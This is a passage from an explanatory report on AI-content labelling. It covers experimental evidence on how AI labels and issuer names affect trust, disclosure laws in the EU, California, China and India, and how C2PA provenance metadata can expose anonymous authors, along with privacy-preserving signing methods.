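If a third of AI pictures are labelled, the average falls by about 0.018, so viewers are still slightly more sceptical of them than they would be without labels. The average would rise only if the platform labelled fewer than about 17% of them. The estimate assumes that the boost to unlabelled pictures stays the same whatever share is labelled, although people might reasonably trust unlabelled pictures more as labelling becomes more complete. Even when the average falls, unlabelled AI pictures gain credibility, including those from people who deliberately removed the marks.

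Other studies differ on the size of the boost. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall change and attributes this to two effects that cancel out. Seeing labels made people more likely to assume that an unlabelled AI image was authentic, but also more suspicious of images in general.

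In an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people were more likely to believe false claims posted with real pictures when other posts had AI labels. This result is more worrying for readers of official news. For example, a real photograph of a flood ten years ago, posted as if it showed today's flood, would correctly have no AI label. Labelling every AI picture correctly would not solve this problem, because the false statement is in the caption.

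A mark on genuine posts might reduce the guessing. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues (2020) in which warnings on some false headlines made the remaining headlines seem more accurate. Adding a "Verified" label to other headlines removed this effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest "human-made" as a similar label for pictures, although nobody could reliably confirm it. A platform could more easily confirm an issuer's name, but the name would not show that a fact-checker had approved the post, as the "Verified" label did for headlines.

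### Whether a name or a provenance panel raises trust

Many experiments on AI labels leave out the issuer, so we can learn little about issuers from them. Pawelczyk and colleagues blurred account names and profile pictures so that people would not judge the posts by who had published them. Blurring was the right choice for measuring an AI label, but it removed the evidence that a reader of an official message would normally look at first. They recommend that future experiments vary the account as well.

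In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) also measured people's opinions of a post but not of the person who posted it, so their results would not show whether a label makes readers distrust that person.

Fewer studies have tested panels that show a file's source and history. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Feng and colleagues, on media with provenance information, among the studies that question how well disclosure works. In January 2026, Young and colleagues were still asking C2PA to base its displays on user research, and they listed confusion about what these marks mean as a separate problem.

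A respected name probably raises belief in false content as well as true content. There is some evidence for this from outside the laboratory: a false bitcoin announcement from the SEC's hijacked but verified account moved the market. We don't know how much the badge contributed, because nobody posted the same words from an unknown account at the same moment, but traders would hardly have reacted that way to a stranger.

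In theory, an issuer's signature also deserves more trust than an AI label that the poster chooses. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how social media posts credit their makers, distinguishes signals kept honest only by social pressure from signals that make deception difficult or risky. A self-declared AI label is the first kind, since anyone can leave it off. A ministry that signs a false notice leaves lasting proof that it did so, which makes lying riskier. An experiment would still have to test whether people trust a signature as much as it deserves, or more.

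Such an experiment could show people the same false notice with and without a panel naming the ministry. If the panel raised belief in the false notice as much as in a true one, people would be reading "the ministry issued this" as "this is correct". The result would also matter for Microsoft's proposal to show the public only high-confidence results, because people may expect more of each mark when they see fewer.

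### When a trusted institution discloses that AI wrote its message

A health ministry that uses a model to draft a notice needs to know whether its reputation will make up for the AI label at the bottom. Testing this requires varying the issuer and the AI label separately, which takes at least four versions of the same text. The ratings below are invented and use a five-point scale.

| | No AI notice | AI notice | Cost of the notice |
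|---|---|---|---|
| Health ministry named | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| No issuer named | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

In this example, the ministry's name raises trust far more than the AI notice lowers it, and the notice lowers trust half as much when the name is present. But people might expect more of a ministry than of a stranger and judge it more harshly for using AI, so the drop in the top row could instead be the larger one.

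Wang and colleagues' experiment comes close to the top row, because every participant saw a page that looked like BBC News. The result suggests that readers rate a familiar news organisation's article lower when a notice attributes it to ChatGPT. The experiment had no second row to compare against, so it does not show whether the BBC's design softened or worsened the effect. The researchers also acknowledge that some readers may have disliked ChatGPT in particular.

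Research on health messages has the same gap. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Lim and Schmälzle found that people rated AI-generated health advice slightly lower when they knew AI had generated it. The comparison shows the effect of disclosure but not how that effect changes when a health ministry signs the advice.

A lower rating does not necessarily make a message less effective. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some labels attributed the message to AI and others to a human expert. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that most participants believed the labels, yet the messages changed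 people's views by almost 10 points regardless of the label.

This is reassuring for a ministry sending vaccination reminders and similar messages, which are meant to get people to act on their content. It is less reassuring about impostors, since an AI label might not make a persuasive fake notice less effective either. Gallegos and colleagues' labels also name either a person or a machine as the author, but official notices often involve both, and the ministry is the issuer either way.

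### From survey answers to behaviour

All of these experiments surveyed people's opinions. In the two experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in misleading AI images but had little effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on them. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), a smaller study with 105 participants, also found that more detailed labels did not change how people engaged with images.

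Behaviour on a real platform may differ. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, summarises an analysis of TikTok data by Carney, Riveros and Tully in which AI disclosures reduced engagement. Viewers felt less connected to creators who seemed to have made less effort. That explanation fits entertainers better than tax offices, because people rarely read a tax office's messages to feel connected to it.

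Survey participants also look at posts more closely than people scrolling on a phone do. They are paid to judge one post, and even then some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants admitted that they had missed the label at first. On a phone, the same small banner would appear among dozens of other posts.

The gap is even wider for fraud, because none of the experiments here tested an AI notice on someone under the kind of pressure that the victim of the fake Singapore prime minister faced. A fall of a quarter of a standard deviation in a survey rating is a modest change in opinion, and it can't be used to estimate how many people would stop a transfer.

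The samples also miss many of the people scammers target. Only 20 of the 877 people in the German experiment were 55 or older. Older participants tended to rate AI pictures as more authentic, even after the researchers controlled for their internet skills.

### Which words keep the claims apart

Wittenberg and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of label wordings. In late 2023, they showed 7,579 Americans one misleading AI-generated image each, with or without a label. The table shows how much the labels changed belief in the post's claim, in standard deviations (the typical spread of people's answers).

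| Label | Experiment | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | October, 3,223 people | −0.14 |
| "Manipulated" | October | −0.27 |
| "False" | October | −0.23 |
| Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead | December, 4,356 people | −0.28 |
| AI-generated, and could mislead | December | −0.34 |

Every post in these experiments was misleading, so any loss of belief was an improvement. But on a ministry's accurate poster with an AI background, the label "manipulated" would probably do more harm than "AI-generated". An earlier study by Epstein and colleagues, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found that people correctly connected "AI generated" with AI content but took "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them.

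People took even the neutral label "AI-generated" as information about whether content was true. Wittenberg and colleagues asked people how much each label had helped them understand how the image was made and whether the content was true. People rated "AI-generated" highly on the first question, which is what the label describes. In the second experiment, they also rated it as more helpful than the warning "could mislead people" for deciding whether the content was true, although only the warning was about that.

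In the German experiment, the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" lowered ratings by almost the same amount. The smaller text under both labels said that the post contained media generated with AI, so the experiment compared AI notices with and without a warning. The similar ratings therefore don't establish that wording hardly matters.

Pawelczyk and colleagues note that in 2024 Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI info", which links to further details. The new wording is vaguer. "Made with AI" is misleading when someone has used AI only to remove a lamp post from a picture. "AI info" avoids that error because it does not say how AI was used until the reader taps it. Readers who never tap it learn only that AI has something to do with the post, and could as easily take the label for a warning as for a note about retouching. The studies by Wittenberg, Pawelczyk and Höltervennhoff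 and their colleagues all tested "AI-generated" instead, so their results do not show how people understand Meta's current label. Instagram also uses "Likely made with AI", which indicates uncertainty but appears in the post's description.

TikTok's labels show readers who is claiming that AI was used in a video. The label reads "Creator labeled as AI-generated" when the person who posted the video discloses the use of AI, and "Contains AI-generated media" when TikTok adds the notice itself. The creator in the first label is only an account holder, whose identity TikTok may not have checked.

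Longer labels may be easier to interpret. In the study with 105 participants, people considered more detailed labels more transparent. The press release about Lin and Zhang's experiment proposes adding a disclaimer to the AI notice, but Lin and Zhang have not yet tested whether the disclaimer stops people from treating the notice as a judgment on accuracy.

*It Works When It Works* is the best evidence that an AI label can tell people how an image was made without changing whether they think it is true. None of these experiments tested a notice that named an issuer and separately disclosed AI use, so no wording has yet been shown to stop readers from confusing the two. Researchers could test this with a poster that gives a vaccination date and reads "Issued by the Health Ministry. AI made the background picture." They could ask readers who published the poster, how the picture was made and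 whether the date is right, then repeat the questions with the second sentence removed. The wording would work if that sentence changed only the answers about the picture.

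## What laws require: naming the sender or disclosing the AI

A health ministry could state on its vaccination poster that the ministry issued it and that AI made the background picture. Most of the AI laws in force in December 2026 require only the second statement, even when their purpose includes stopping impostors. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list impersonation and fraud among the risks that disclosing AI use should reduce. The laws that deal directly with who sent a message mostly apply whether or not the sender used AI.

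### The EU's rules for AI companies and their customers

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It sets duties for "providers", which put an AI system on the market under their own name, and "deployers", which use one in their work. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a tax office that drafts notices with it is a deployer. Three of these duties affect messages.

| Who has the duty | What they have to do |
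|---|---|
| Provider of a system that interacts with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| Provider of a system that generates content | Mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated |
| Deployer | Disclose deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest |

This law defines a deepfake as AI-made audio, video or imagery that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Providers do not have to mark the output of tools that only help with standard editing.

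The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty for systems already on the market before 2 August. That period has just ended, so all three duties now apply in full. A deepfake made before August needs no label, but AI text generated before then may need one if someone publishes it now.

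The deployer and the issuer can be different parties. Suppose a ministry commissions an agency to make a vaccination film and lets the agency decide whether to use AI. The ministry issues the film, but under the Commission's guidelines it is not a deployer, so the duty to label any deepfake would fall on the agency. A platform that only hosts the film has no such duty under Article 50.

A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

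The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. The European Commission judged the code adequate on 8 July, according to *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morais Leitão. The Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for the part on providers, and Getty Images and Lufthansa for the part on deployers.

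Under the code, providers attach signed metadata to files that can hold it and hide a watermark in the content. The metadata must record whether AI generated or altered the file. The code only encourages providers to add their own name, the name of the AI system and the time. A provider could therefore comply by recording only that AI generated the file, although its signing certificate would often reveal its name. The record does not have to identify the ministry that publishes the file.

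Providers must also let people download a signed copy of a detection result, with a hash of the checked file. A journalist could use this to prove which file a detector checked, which a screenshot cannot do.

Deployers can use an EU icon that reads "AI + GENERATED" or "AI + MODIFIED" but does not name anyone. In user tests, icons with a clear text label did better than those without one.

Article 50 does not cover fakes made without AI, such as a photograph retouched by hand. But the EU's Digital Services Act suggests, among other measures, that very large platforms mark pictures, audio and video that falsely appear authentic, however they were made.

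### How a responsible publisher replaces the AI label

The EU's duty to label AI-generated text applies only when the text is available to a fairly large, open-ended audience and informs it about a matter of public interest, such as health, safety or public services. A letter refusing one customer's loan is private correspondence, so this rule does not require the bank to label it, even if no employee read it.

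Published text also needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. The Commission expects reviewers to know the subject and at least check the facts. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

| AI-written text in the Commission's examples | AI label needed? |
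|---|---|
| A public safety warning that an official approved before release | No |
| A storm warning that a weather institute posted without human review | Yes |
| A translated article whose translation a person reviewed | No |
| An article that another AI system reviewed and an editor checked only for grammar | Yes |
| An approved text that AI then changed in substance | Yes |

This exception replaces a generation claim with something close to an origin claim. Readers of the approved safety warning can find out which agency is responsible for it, but they do not learn that a model wrote it. The agency's name is weaker evidence than a digital signature because a fraudster can copy the name.

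The case for the exception is that most readers of a public notice need someone to hold responsible. If a warning about contaminated water lists the wrong streets, residents need to know who can correct it. An AI label would not help them, and it could make them doubt a correct warning, as it made readers doubt an article styled like BBC News in the British experiment. The exception also gives agencies a reason to check AI drafts, since a law that required a label on every such text would apply whether or not anyone had checked it.

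The first argument against it is that some readers care about authorship itself. Someone who reads a minister's published apology may want to know whether the minister or a model wrote it, and they cannot learn that from a press office's approval.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a review took place. The Commission's guidelines rule out cursory approval, but Bontcheva and colleagues' code does not require publishers to document each review. Signatories have to identify the responsible party and describe their procedures and staffing. (Media companies can rely on their existing editorial standards instead.)

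The staffing information would expose only the worst cases. Suppose a website publishes 600 AI-written articles a day and has two reviewers, each working eight hours. They can spend at most 96 seconds on each article, which is rarely enough to check its facts. A site with the same staff and 20 articles a day would have 48 minutes for each, but a regulator could not tell from those figures whether anyone had read them.

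The exception seems justified for factual notices, because a knowledgeable official can correct errors that a label would leave in place. Its main weakness is the missing evidence, which publishers could partly supply by recording who approved each text and when. The code allows such records but does not require them.

The exception applies only to text. A minister who approves a realistic AI-generated video of a real hospital must still ensure it carries a label. That difference is reasonable because viewers may mistake the video for a recording of a real scene.

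The exception also does not cancel the provider's duty to mark its output. A newspaper can lawfully publish an AI-drafted article without a label even if the text still contains the provider's watermark, so finding the watermark does not prove that the newspaper broke the rule.

### California's rules for AI companies and platforms

Fábrega and colleagues collected 43 American and European legislative documents on AI marking up to early January 2025, and only seven were enacted laws. California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, began to apply on 2 August 2026, after a later law, AB 853, delayed it from January, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

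The act covers publicly accessible AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, its duties apply to images, video and audio but not to text. As far as is feasible and reasonable, providers must embed a hidden disclosure in these files that includes their own name, the name and version of the AI system, the time and a unique identifier. California therefore requires providers to record a name that the EU code only encourages them to add. Providers must also offer users an optional visible label and a free tool for detecting content from their own systems.

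The detection tool must report *system provenance data* and withhold *personal provenance data*. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.1* defines system provenance data as information about a file's history that nobody could reasonably link to a particular user. It can describe the type of device or service that made the file, or concern the file's authenticity. Personal provenance data contains personal information, or details of a device or service that someone could reasonably link to a particular user.

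| Detail in the poster's file | Likely category |
|---|---|
| Name and version of the image generator | System |
| Name of the designer | Personal |
| Serial number of the designer's camera | Personal, if someone could link it to the designer |
| Name of the health ministry | Unclear |

The ministry's name is probably not personal provenance data, because it is not information about an individual. If the ministry counts as a "user" of the design software, its name points to a particular user and may not be system provenance data either. In that case, the act does not clearly require providers to show the name or to hide it.

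Withholding personal data protects the designer, and it matters even more to people who publish anonymously. But it also limits the tool's use against impostors. A victim who checked a fake picture of a minister could learn which company's system generated it, but not who used the system. The company might know who did, as ElevenLabs did after the New Hampshire robocall.

AB 853 extends the rules to large platforms from 1 January 2027. According to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), these platforms will have to show whether AI generated or altered a file, the name of the system or device, and any digital signature. They will also have to let users view or download this information instead of removing it. That would be a large change, because platforms now remove most of it.

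A platform could follow these rules and still leave readers unsure who issued a poster, because the signature on it usually belongs to the maker of the design software. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation. According to the text reproduced by CalMatters, a 2026 bill, AB 2713, would excuse platforms from acting on provenance data that does not follow widely adopted standards.

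### AI-written messages from Californian clinics and state agencies

Two other California laws cover text and apply to the institutions that send it. AB 3030 applies to health providers and SB 896 to state agencies. Both took effect on 1 January 2025.

If a clinic uses a model to write a message explaining a patient's blood test, AB 3030 requires the message to include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human at the clinic. The clinic can leave both out if a licensed or certified health provider has read and reviewed the message. An appointment reminder needs no notice, because the law covers only clinical information.

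SB 896 applies when a state agency uses generative AI to communicate directly with someone about government services and benefits. An AI-written email about unemployment benefits, for example, must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a human employee. The law has no exemption for messages that a human has reviewed, so an agency is safest keeping the notice even after an employee has checked the email.

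| | EU rule for published text | AB 3030 | SB 896 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers private messages | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human review removes the AI notice | Yes, if someone also holds editorial responsibility | Yes, if a licensed or certified provider does it | No |
| What the recipient gets if the notice stays | The AI label | The notice and a human contact | The notice and a human contact |

Of the two Californian laws, AB 3030 is closer to the EU's approach because it also accepts a qualified person's review in place of disclosure. But it does not require the clinic to name the reviewer. A patient who receives a reviewed message may not know that a model drafted it or who checked it.

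The human contact helps someone who doubts a genuine message, but it offers little protection against a fake one. A fraudster can copy the AI notice and put a different phone number under it.

### China and India: identifying the AI service

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text as well as images, audio and video. They require AI services to put visible or audible labels on many kinds of generated content and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The hidden label contains the name or code of the AI service and a reference number for the content.

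Chinese platforms then have to check for these labels and tell users how strong the evidence is. If a platform finds the hidden label, it tells users that the post is AI-generated. If the file has no hidden label but the person posting it declares AI use, the platform tells users that the post may be AI-generated. If the platform only detects other traces of AI, it marks the post as suspected AI-generated content. These three notices give readers more information than a single label would, although they only address whether AI generated the post.

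A user can ask a Chinese AI service for a file without the visible label. The service must explain the user's labelling duties and keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. Investigators may therefore be able to trace the user even if readers cannot identify them.

India's rules, in effect since 20 February 2026, cover realistic synthetic audio, images and video, but not plain text. Services that make such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with an identifier for the service. Large social media companies must ask users whether a post is synthetic and take steps to check the answer. In both countries, a bank's AI-generated advert could meet these rules with a record that identifies the AI service but not the bank.

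### Laws about who sent the message

A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule, in force since April 2024, forbids anyone engaged in commerce to falsely pose as a government body or a company, or to misrepresent a connection with one. The rule applies whether a fraudster types a fake tax notice or generates it with an AI model. The FTC can seek civil penalties against violators and refunds for victims.

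The rule is limited to commerce, so it might not have covered the New Hampshire robocall, a political message that asked voters to stay at home. The FCC's ruling on AI voices does cover such calls, and it is unusual because using AI triggers a duty to name the issuer.

The FTC rule punishes false claims about who sent a message, but it does not require a real tax office to prove that its messages are genuine. The EU's eIDAS Regulation, a law on electronic identification, lets organisations do this with an *electronic seal*, in practice an organisation's digital signature. For the strongest kind, a qualified seal, a supervised company checks a ministry's identity and issues a certificate. The ministry must also create the seal with an approved device that protects its secret key.

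Courts throughout the EU must then presume that the sealed document is intact and came from the named organisation. Anyone who disputes this must produce evidence. The presumption does not cover whether the contents are true or whether AI wrote them.

EU countries publish official lists of the companies that may issue these certificates, which solves part of the trust-list problem for documents such as PDF letters. Tools that check Content Credentials may still not accept these certificates. The eIDAS Regulation also lets organisations decide whether to seal ordinary public notices.

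### Whom each law requires someone to name

The table shows the position in December 2026. A law that requires "neither" may still require an AI notice.

| Rule | Status | Name required |
|---|---|---|
| EU marking by AI providers | In force, grace period over | Neither, though the code encourages naming the model provider |
| EU labels for deepfakes and public-interest text | In force | Neither |
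| EU exception for reviewed text | In force | The party with editorial responsibility, usually the issuer |
| California SB 942 | In force | Model provider |
| California AB 853, platform duties | From 1 January 2027 | The AI system or device |
| California AB 3030 | In force | Neither, but a human contact unless a licensed or certified provider reviewed the message |
| California SB 896 | In force | Neither, but a human contact |
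| China's labelling measures | In force | The AI service, by name or code |
| India's 2026 rules | In force | The AI service, through an identifier |
| US FTC impersonation rule | In force | Neither, but it forbids a false issuer |
| EU electronic seals | In force, voluntary | Issuer, if it uses a seal |

### One flood warning under both systems

Suppose a river is rising and a city council uses a model to draft a 60-word warning. An officer compares the draft with the river gauge and the evacuation map, corrects a street name and approves the text. The council posts it on its website and social media accounts.

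In the EU, the council is a deployer and the warning is public-interest text. The warning needs no AI label, because the officer checked the substance and the council is responsible for publishing it. The council should make its contact details easy for residents to find. At about 80 tokens, the warning is also too short for the code to require a watermark, so a resident might have no way to tell that a model drafted it.

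Article 50 lets the council either have an officer check the draft or publish it with an AI label. If the river rises at 3 a.m. and no officer is available, the council can use the label. This is faster than checking, but a label would not correct errors such as a wrong street name.

The same warning in California needs no AI notice, whether or not anyone checks it. SB 942 does not apply to text, AB 3030 covers clinical information, and SB 896 covers state agencies but not city councils. None of these laws requires the council to name a responsible official either.

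| Change to the warning | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the text | The council adds an AI label | No AI notice |
| AI rewrites the text after approval | The council adds a label or has the new version reviewed | No AI notice |
| The council adds a realistic AI picture of the city's bridge under water | The council labels the picture, even if an officer approved it | A large AI provider embeds its own name in the picture, but the council need not label it |
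| A state agency sends the checked text directly to residents | No AI label | SB 896 requires a notice if the warning counts as a communication about government services |

Suppose a fraudster copies the council's warning and adds a link where residents can "reserve" a place in a shelter for $40. In the United States, this would break the FTC's rule, which covers posing as a local government. In the EU, it would break ordinary fraud laws, and Article 50 would at most also require the fraudster to label the text as AI-generated.

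These laws can help punish the fraudster later, but a resident has to decide within minutes whether to trust the link. A sealed PDF would help anyone who knew to expect one and had software that recognised the seal. Most people would read the warning on a phone and have to rely on the sender's name or account, or look up the council's website themselves. None of the rules in the table requires the council to give residents a way to verify that it issued the warning.

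## Disclosing AI use without exposing the author

Residents deciding whether to trust a flood warning need to know who issued it, but someone who films a company intimidating its workers may need to stay anonymous. Software that records whether AI made a video can also record the author's name, location and device, which can reveal who they are.

### The filmmaker in WITNESS's scenario

*C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a July 2026 report by the human rights group WITNESS, uses seven scenarios to show how this could happen. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* reproduces one about a documentary filmmaker. Her distributors require her to use software that supports Content Credentials. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software uses the identity assertion to add her account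 details to every file she exports. She could turn this off in an advanced settings panel that she has never opened.

Months later she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise. She sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad, but the file contains her name. She has not used AI at any point.

The filmmaker, the clip and the software's default setting are fictional, but the identity assertion is real, and software could add one in this way. Doing so would go against C2PA's guidance, which tells software makers to get a creator's clear consent before collecting such data. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), an analysis for the nonprofit research group World Privacy Forum, points out that C2PA cannot force anyone to follow that guidance.

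AI laws play a smaller part in the scenario than Techdirt's title suggests, because the distributors are the ones insisting on the software. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* describes a real change made in response to new rules. In August 2026, the company began automatically adding C2PA metadata to files that people create or edit with AI in its applications. That policy alone would not cover the filmmaker's clip, but the laws do make this kind of software more common, which makes it more likely that someone will overlook a setting.

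Ordinary metadata has already exposed people. WITNESS's presentation *Harms Modelling in the C2PA* cites John McAfee, the fugitive software entrepreneur whose location leaked through a photograph's metadata in 2012. McAfee could have argued that someone had edited the coordinates, but that would have been much harder if a trusted camera had signed them.

### Which details the generation claim needs

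C2PA puts the claim about AI generation in the record of actions and the ai-disclosure assertion, neither of which has to identify a person. Most of the details that could expose an author are in other parts of the manifest or outside the file.

| Detail | How it can expose the author | Does the generation claim need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Account name or email address | It identifies the author directly | No |
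| Signing certificate | Files signed with the same certificate must share a source | It needs a trusted signature, but not one that links an author's files |
| Device identifier | A serial number can lead to the device's owner | No |
| Location and time of capture | They place the author at the scene | No, although a signed time helps show that the certificate was valid |
| Manifest stored online | It may keep details that the author removed from the file | No, but it can restore an AI value that a platform stripped |
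| Lookup number in a watermark | It leads from a copy of the file to the stored manifest | No, because a mark that only indicates AI is enough |
| Server records | They can show who signed or checked a file, and from where | No, if the device can do the work offline |

A watermark needs only one bit to indicate that AI made a picture. A 40-bit number can distinguish about a trillion files, so it can help someone find a particular manifest or a particular author. Linking the number to either requires a database, so the database's operator controls what people can learn from it.

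This risk is hard to remove. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026) proposes a way for cameras to authenticate photographs while protecting photographers' privacy, but in versions that allow lookups, the server that receives the photographs still keeps a table of transaction numbers that someone could use to connect records. If one of the design's safeguards fails, an adversary who already has a photograph can also confirm whether a particular device authenticated it.

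Details that seem harmless separately can identify someone when combined. Suppose 5,000 people attend a protest and one of them posts an anonymous video of police violence. If the manifest shows a phone model that one in 50 protesters owns, 100 people remain. If one in ten of those was on the right street at the recorded time, the police have ten people to question.

In another of WITNESS's fictional scenarios, a human rights organisation removes its name from footage of war crimes. But it used the same unusual tool to sign this footage and other videos that it published under its own name. A hostile government compares the signatures and works out which organisation has staff in the area.

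Checking a file can also expose the person who checks it. If a reader's software contacts a remote server, the server can record the reader's internet address, the time and the file being checked. Techdirt quotes WITNESS's finding that the C2PA specifications include no way to refuse this and do not require anyone to disclose it.

### Signing with the tool's name

The simplest protection is for the camera or editing program to sign the manifest in its own name. C2PA's core standard already works this way to remain "maximally privacy-preserving", according to C2PA's *FAQs*.

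A tool's signature can still connect an author's files if the tool uses the same key every time. If someone posts holiday photographs under their real name and protest photographs anonymously, both sets would contain the same public key. Anyone could compare the keys and find out who posted the protest photographs.

*How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes how Google's Pixel 10 phone avoids this by using a new key for every photograph. The phone's security chip generates the key. The phone then proves to Google's certificate authority that it is a genuine device running the genuine camera app, without using the owner's account. The authority issues a certificate, which the phone uses to sign a single photograph. The phone can also sign its own timestamps, so it does not have to contact a timestamp server when someone takes a picture.

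Lynch and Hanna write that nobody, including Google, can use these credentials to link photographs to each other or to their owner. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) is more cautious, because an authority can always recognise a certificate it issued. Google's assurance therefore depends partly on its policy of not logging internet addresses or similar information. If a government ordered Google to keep such logs, the certificates could become traceable. The manifest also shows what kind of phone took the picture.

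### Making the name optional

C2PA responds to privacy concerns by saying that authors can choose whether to add their identity. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* call this "entirely optional". The choice protects people who know about it, but WITNESS's filmmaker did not know that the option was already set in her software. Defaults also vary. Goldman (2025), in *Big Tech’s standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line*, reports that TikTok opted its users in to Content Credentials automatically, while Meta and Adobe generally let creators decide.

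An author who adds an identity to a file may also have to trust an intermediary. Kaye and Dixon describe services that check an author's social media accounts or identity documents and then vouch for the author in each new file. If the author later removes the name from a file, the service may still have a record linking the author to it.

An identity assertion could in principle reveal only part of an identity, such as membership of a journalists' union. But the manifest also contains the claim signer's certificate. Paquin warns that this certificate can link an author's files even if the identity assertion does not.

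### Removing the name afterwards

C2PA also allows *redaction*, which means removing an assertion from a manifest. In C2PA's example, a human rights defender films police violence and sends the signed footage to a human rights organisation. The organisation removes the information about the defender but keeps the rest of the credential, which may help a court accept the footage as evidence.

To redact an assertion, editing software deletes it and writes a new manifest recording the deletion. Viewers can usually still see what type of information is missing. Kaye and Dixon note that the software cannot redact the record of actions, because people need it to understand the file's history. This rule helps keep the author's identity separate from the disclosure of AI use, since the organisation can remove the defender's name without removing a value that indicates AI use.

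Redaction works only if the name and the AI value are in different assertions. According to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content*, the EU's code encourages companies to leave privacy-sensitive information out of AI metadata, or to store it separately if a user wants it included. California instead requires detection tools to withhold personal data, but this does not remove the data from the file.

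Anyone with the original file can undo a redaction, including police who seize the organisation's computers. A watermark in the redacted video may also lead to a stored copy of the earlier manifest. C2PA therefore recommends that companies storing manifests let creators delete them or keep them out of public searches, but the defender has to rely on the company to do this.

The organisation could delete the whole manifest instead. Viewers would then lose the signed evidence that a camera recorded the footage, and a watermark might still lead to a stored copy of the manifest.

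### Pseudonyms and group signatures

A *pseudonymous credential* lets an author build a reputation without giving a real name. Paquin's example is an artist like Banksy, who could create a certificate, publish it on a website and use it to sign every new picture. Fans could then tell the artist's work from imitations. They could also link all of the artist's pictures, so one picture that revealed the artist's name would expose the rest. Because no outside authority vouches for the certificate, it is of little use to an unknown witness with a single video.

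A witness may benefit more from proving that they belong to a trusted group. With a *group signature*, a news agency's 200 photographers each have their own secret key, but they all share one public key. A viewer who checks a photograph against the public key learns that one of the 200 signed it, but not which one.

In the usual design, a manager holds an extra key that reveals the signer. The agency could use that key to find a photographer who had signed a fake, but a court could also order the agency to use it, and a thief could copy it. Paquin describes a news organisation that would prefer to be unable to identify its photographers, so that nobody can compel it to.

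Paquin has prototyped two ways to do this. One uses a signature scheme called BBS. The agency signs a credential containing the photographer's name and employer, and the photographer's software derives a new proof from it for each picture. The proof shows only the employer and is tied to that picture's hash. Neither viewers nor the agency can trace the proof to the photographer.

The other prototype uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Software replaces the signer's certificate in an ordinary signed photograph with a proof that the photograph was signed using a valid certificate from a trusted authority. This works with existing cameras and certificates, but current checking tools cannot read the result. The C2PA standard does not yet support the BBS method either.

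All of these methods reveal the group, and a small group offers little protection. If the agency has only one photographer in a city, a proof that "an agency photographer" took a picture there identifies that person. Without a manager's key, the agency cannot find out which member lent their key to a propagandist.

### Whether optional identity is optional enough

WITNESS supports provenance technology, and in its *Trustworthy by Design*, Jacobo Castellanos says the technology should authenticate content while protecting the people who create it. In practice, this means recording how someone made a video without requiring their name.

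C2PA's core standard already lets people disclose AI use without identifying the author, but a government could require identification without changing the standard. WITNESS gives the example of a law that makes journalists register their identities before their work can carry verified credentials. In its own harms assessment, which Kaye and Dixon quote, C2PA acknowledges that governments could use certificates issued to citizens to suppress speech or persecute journalists.

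Kaye and Dixon argue that moving names out of the core standard has not settled the privacy question. Companies that handle a file can read far more of its metadata than viewers see in the short label. They quote an election specialist who tested Content Credentials on an observation mission and warned that the metadata can identify a particular smartphone and its owner. The SMPTE conference talk *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* (2025) raises a similar concern about field journalists whose location or equipment could put them in physical danger.

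C2PA's critics also question how voluntary the system will be if people distrust files without credentials. C2PA advises against judging files that way, but it cannot control what distributors, platforms or viewers do. WITNESS's filmmaker needed her distributors, so she had no real choice about using the software. C2PA is right that the generation claim does not need her name, but that alone would not have protected her, as its critics point out.

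### The case for naming the signer

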